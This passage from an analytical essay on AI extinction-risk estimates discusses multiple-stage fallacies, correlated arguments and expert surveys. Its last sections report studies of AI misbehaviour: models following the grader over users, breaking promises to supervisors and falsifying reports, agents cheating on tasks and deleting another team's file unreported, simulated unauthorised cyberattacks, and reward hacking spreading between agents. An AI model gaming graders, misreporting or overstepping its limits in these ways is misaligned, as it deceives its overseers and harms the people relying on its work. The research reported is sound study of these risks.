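- If they don't, a near miss might frighten people into shutting the systems down (60%).
- If none of this happens, AI might still be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

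The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called this the multiple-stage fallacy in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). The blogger had expected this objection and answered that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He thought Trump's early wins made the later ones very likely, but that a misaligned AI that had given no warning would still be far from certain to kill everyone.

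Harms replied that the blogger had stated the condition without applying it. The blogger thought researchers could solve alignment partly because they can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. But anyone estimating that stage has already assumed that ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, has failed. Counting reinforcement learning again makes the two stages look more independent than they are.

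The 60% estimate for a shutdown drew the sharpest criticism. An AI at this stage has to be powerful enough to count as superintelligent, yet weak enough for people to catch and stop. It also has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. The blogger cited the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl as a precedent, but Harms pointed out that many countries kept their reactors and some are building more. Harms thought a frightening incident might instead lead governments to take over the research and race each other. When Harms asked what would trigger a shutdown, the blogger suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise.

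Harms noted that five requirements at 80% each would give only a one-in-three chance of success. This calculation is a good reason to doubt the 60%, but it treats the stages as independent when they are probably related. A world that had noticed the danger and united against it would be more likely to win and to enforce a ban.

Even if Harms is right about this stage, the total risk rises less than one might expect. Replacing 60% with 33% raises it from 2.6% to 4.3%, and removing the stage entirely raises it to 6.5%. The double counting matters about as much. If the chance of solving alignment after ordinary training fails is 30% instead of 70%, the total rises to 6%, and also using the 33% chance of a shutdown raises it to 10%. The disagreement over alignment therefore deserves at least as much attention as the stage that looks weakest.

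The five stages also cover only the risk from misalignment, which the blogger calculated as 2.6%. He separately gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, so quoting the 2.6% as his estimate of the total danger from AI leaves out most of it.

Harms would have preferred two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might be fine anyway. That avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it combines easy alignment, difficult alignment and human victory in a single judgement, so Carlsmith's warning about hidden assumptions applies. Using two stages also doesn't settle the probability. The blogger's figures imply a 2.9% risk from misalignment if people build superintelligence, while Harms considered any probability of doom below 5% overconfident or uninformed.

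### Listing too many routes

The opposite error makes a disaster look too likely. A disjunctive claim, unlike a conjunctive one, needs only one of its parts to be true. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total is only 18%. Reluctance to go below 10% for each route can therefore inflate the total, just as reluctance to go above 80% for each step can make a long chain look too unlikely.

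The routes may also depend on a shared condition. If all ten require AI systems to escape human control, and the probability of that is 20%, the total probability can't exceed 20%, however many such routes someone adds. Multiplying probabilities as if the routes were independent would ignore this limit.

Harms gave an example of how easily the error arises. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year. Someone who knows little about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival that year sounds cautious. Using the same figure for all hundred years gives a 63% chance of doom. Nobody has provided evidence for that total, which comes entirely from repeating a default guess.

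People can make a case for safety in the same way. If disaster needs five steps, an optimist can present the possible failure of each step as a separate source of hope, as Bentham's Bulldog's list does. The probabilities and the possible mistakes are the same whether a writer calls the argument a chain leading to doom or a list of ways to escape it.

### Confidence that outruns the argument

Christiano (2022) made a similar criticism of Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could happen abruptly, but he objected to Yudkowsky's level of confidence. He thought many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training were roughly right but "too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference".

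He also thought Yudkowsky inferred too much from his institute's failure to find a mathematical formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction. Christiano considered this failure weak evidence that the goal is unworkable, because society had spent very little effort on it and established fields routinely solve problems that the institute could not have solved.

Christiano's most important objection was that Yudkowsky readily allowed that a future AI might find a way to cause trouble that nobody has thought of, but gave much less credit to future researchers for finding solutions that nobody has thought of. He noted that good outcomes, like bad ones, can come about in any of several ways. In 2013 he had made a similar complaint about people who search only for the drawbacks of growth. The remedy in both cases is to search equally hard on both sides.

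Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so the post is better evidence of his views than of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Several also depend on his expectation that AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn from weaker systems. He has since become less sure of this. In 2026 another researcher reported that Christiano now gave a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which Christiano defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. If progress is faster than he expected, researchers will have less time to find the solutions he hoped for.

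The warning against long chains is therefore a reason to doubt near-certainty on either side. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on every serious route to safety failing, and confident optimism depends on at least one working in practically every plausible future. The evidence isn't strong enough to establish either claim.

### Acting on a low probability

A low probability of disaster can still be a good reason to act. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family should obviously refuse, even though the jump would probably succeed.

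The same reasoning applies to the 2.6% estimate. If the catastrophe killed all 8.3 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be about 216 million. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 22 million lives in expectation. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on the enormous speculative values that decided Karnofsky's choice between the vaccine charity and the space charity. However, it assumes that the measure would reduce the risk, which needs separate evidence.

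Cheap and clearly useful precautions are worth taking whether the risk is 2.6% or 10%. Bentham's Bulldog called even his own estimate of 2.6% insanely high and wanted far more work on alignment. The number matters more for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which could delay large benefits and would be hard to enforce. Someone nearly certain of doom may think only a ban is worth pursuing, while someone who puts the risk at 2.6% has good reason to support many smaller measures.

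People can undervalue those smaller measures by treating them as steps in a chain. One person who had talked to many attendees at an effective altruism conference noticed that they often dismissed a policy or technical success because it would be useless without some harder step afterwards. The person argued that the harder step may well never happen, and the first success could still matter a great deal. Suppose a safety rule is worth 10 if an international treaty follows and 2 if it doesn't, and the treaty has a 20% chance. The rule's expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6. Someone who assumes the rule is worthless without the treaty would calculate only 2. A sequence thinker can avoid this mistake by including the outcome without a treaty in the model, but first has to notice that the rule can be useful in that case.

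## Independent lines of support and the case for AI risk

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, described a change in how he handled questions that clear-cut evidence can't settle. He had spent a lot of time looking for one relatively strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and new evidence kept overturning his view. People whose opinions held up better seemed to rely on several weak arguments that supported the same conclusion. Sinick came to think that four to eight weak arguments, if largely independent, are often better than one relatively strong argument and can justify enough confidence to act.

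An argument doubles the odds of a conclusion if the evidence it cites is twice as likely to turn up when the conclusion is true as when it is false. Five independent arguments of that strength double the odds five times, from 1 to 1 (a probability of 50%) to 32 to 1 (97%). If one of the five turns out to be worthless, the odds are still 16 to 1 (94%), whereas one bad step in a five-step chain would leave the conclusion unsupported.

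Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. He gave six weak arguments, including that such graduates earn more on average, that well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom supports the claim. Each argument had a plausible counterargument. If the counterarguments were independent and each had a 50% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Some of them overlapped, so Sinick settled for roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

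The 1.5% is the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false, since a weak argument that survives its counterargument is still weak. But if three of the six survive and each doubles the odds, even odds become 8 to 1, or 89%, which is close to Sinick's figure.

### Arguments that come too easily

Critics pointed out that people can easily invent weak arguments for a side they already favour, but wanting a conclusion to be true doesn't make it easier to prove rigorously. People also hear more arguments from their own group. Suppose each side of a question has five arguments, and each argument doubles the odds in its side's favour. Someone who hears all five from friends and only one from the other side would arrive at odds of 16 to 1, although the full set of arguments leaves the odds even.

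Sinick accepted that this was a serious weakness. He recommended listing the weak arguments on both sides before weighing them and, when the stakes are high, asking opponents for theirs. He also suggested writing down four to eight things one would expect to see if the claim were true, and checking them. Checking predictions is the better safeguard because they can turn out to be false, while people who look for supporting arguments almost always find some.

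Helen Toner, later a member of OpenAI's board, raised a related worry in a comment on Karnofsky's 2014 post for GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that someone who gives a single unconvincing reason for a belief may be weighing many perspectives that are hard to put into words. Toner thought this looked very similar to rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another, however little it had to do with the original conclusion. Beckstead worried about doing this himself. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and say that nine are left, and few critics will bother to refute several at once.

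Karnofsky agreed that the danger was real. He said that he often mistook rationalisation for sound judgement and the reverse, and that he gave a person's view intermediate weight until he could tell which it was. He added that people can rationalise with sequence thinking too, although critics can catch them more easily.

Beckstead's remedy was to re-examine the other arguments whenever one of them is seriously weakened. This makes sense because lowering the odds from 32:1 to 16:1 is right only if the failed argument was independent of the other four. If all five came from the same enthusiasm or the same unreliable book, the failure of one is evidence against the rest, and the odds should fall further.

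### When support shares a source

Sinick gave an example of how seemingly independent lines of support can all mislead for the same reason. An investor likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, talented people are joining it, and the project looks good on its merits. A bubble could produce all four signs, since it would also bias the investor's judgement of the project.

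Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each sign appears 80% of the time if the startup is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the signs are independent, seeing all four multiplies the odds that the startup is sound by 16. Now suppose that 40% of unsound startups are in a bubble that produces all four signs, and the rest show none. Each sign still doubles the odds on its own. But all four appear together in 41% of sound startups and 40% of unsound ones, so seeing all four leaves the odds almost unchanged.

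Karnofsky's formula for combining estimates has the same weakness. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that someone could add a slight variation of an existing model and count it as new information. Karnofsky conceded that his simplified version assumed independence and so exaggerated how much robustness each extra model adds. Four independent estimates, each with an uncertainty of $20, have a combined uncertainty of $10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty is about $16, and adding more such estimates can't bring it below about $14.

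Routes to a disaster can depend on a shared premise in the same way. If three independent routes each have a probability of 20%, there is a 49% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Suppose instead that all three require AI systems to pursue aims their developers didn't intend, which has a probability of 50%, and that if this happens, each route independently has a 40% chance. Each route still has a probability of 20% overall, but the chance that at least one leads to disaster is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39%, and it can't exceed 50% because every route requires the shared premise.

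Evidence about the shared premise can therefore matter more than another route. A fourth route like the others would raise the total probability from 39% to 44%, while evidence that raised the probability of the premise from 50% to 80% would raise the total to 63%.

### Karnofsky and the missing experts

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his main points was that future AI might be a tool that gives people information and leaves decisions to them, rather than an agent that acts on its own. Another was that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute.

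Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, replied that the institute's case was much less conjunctive than it looked, because its work could help in several ways. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his criticisms, but he thought a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation, since donors would have fewer specific results to check.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky described how his view changed. When he first encountered ideas about AI risk in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge them, and he treated the lack of expert endorsements as the most important fact about them. He assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. By 2012 he thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those counterarguments.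 Someone tallying weak arguments would have counted the silence and the distinction separately, although Karnofsky's confidence in each partly depended on the other.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed largely uninterested in AI risk or afraid of appearing unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made arguments very similar to MIRI's, but it attracted a lot of positive attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that getting AI systems to share human values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined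 did not exist and that no established field had the relevant expertise.

He also had direct reasons to change his mind. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. MIRI had also become better run.

In the 2014 post, Karnofsky had compared expert opinion to the price in an efficient market, which an amateur should not expect to beat. The comparison works only if enough experts have examined the argument. AI researchers might have stayed silent because they had found a flaw in it or because they had never looked at it, so their silence was weak evidence either way. The episode doesn't discredit outside views in general, since the reception of Bostrom's book was itself outside-view evidence and helped correct the mistake.

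Karnofsky resolved to read less into missing endorsements and to give more weight to arguments that the effective altruism community takes seriously. The second change is risky because members of that community often learned the arguments from one another.

Christiano has also been open about his mistakes. Discussing his views on alignment in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that "six years ago, I reasoned incorrectly about lots of things". That was 2013, the year of his essay on brittle arguments, though the remark was about alignment. He had thought that a safe AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might be enough for AI to respect people's short-term preferences so that they stayed informed and could correct its course later. His views had changed a lot each year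 around 2014 and much less by 2019. That is a sign of robustness in Karnofsky's sense, although Christiano also noticed that researchers at different organisations were converging, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from the same month, Christiano considered AI risk large but gave two reasons for being more optimistic than MIRI. One was that he expected few problems to reduce the value of the future by as much as 10%. The other was that there are several "saving throws", or further chances to avoid disaster. Such chances help most if they don't all fail for the same reason.

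### What researchers think now

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to future AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so neither number deserves much trust as a forecast.

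The survey does undermine the assumption Karnofsky made in 2012. If AI researchers knew of a decisive objection, the typical answer should have been close to zero. Expert opinion is therefore a separate line of support, but only partly, because many respondents had probably met the same conceptual arguments. The answers also predate the experiments of 2026.

### Models that follow the grader

AI developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, often with an automated grader deciding which outputs to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this training teaches models to follow the grader instead of the people the grader is meant to represent. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has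 learned about the grader's preferences. Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want.

The team trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one coding style and users who favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies then wrote code in the grader's preferred style, the grader had more influence than the users. The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often attributed it to other parties too. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did poorly on the model trained to please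 users.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The balance between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed those preferences, the rate was 9%. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents.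 A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

These results strengthen the conceptual argument's premise that ordinary training can produce aims the developers did not intend, but they are not a separate argument for catastrophe. In Carlsmith's calculation, raising the corresponding premise from 40% to 60% would increase the total probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.7%, and raising it to 100% would increase the total to only 13%, if nothing else changed. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. They did not test whether models seek power, whether the effect survives safety training, or whether people could correct it in time.

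The study is also relevant to evidence that AI is safe. If a model behaves well because it has learned that graders reward good behaviour, its passes on ten safety tests may all have the same cause, just as a bubble can produce all the signs of a healthy sector. Passing the tenth test would then add little evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.

### How often AI agents cheat

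The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

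OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

The tracker provides evidence about the same premise as the o3 study, and some of it points the other way. Differences this large suggest that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating and that developers can reduce it. But a model could score 0.8% because it reliably does what people want or because it recognises that it is being tested, and the rates don't show which. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which prevents memorisation but doesn't stop a model from recognising a test.

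Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the further inference that such cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. That is plausible, but the tracker doesn't test it, and a low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to high-stakes settings either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the earlier GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models in simulated cyber tests with its protective filters off. Cheating can also go unnoticed, so AISI treats the rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

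Rates for single agents may also be misleading when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

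This is a new reason for concern because it weakens the idea that several safeguards will rarely fail together. Suppose a system goes wrong only if three agents all cheat, and each does so 4% of the time on its own. All three cheat about once in 15,600 attempts if they act independently, but about once in 28 if the second and third each copy earlier cheating 94% of the time. Developers could restore some independence by preventing agents from seeing each other's work, but agents built from the same model would still share any flaws it picked up in training.
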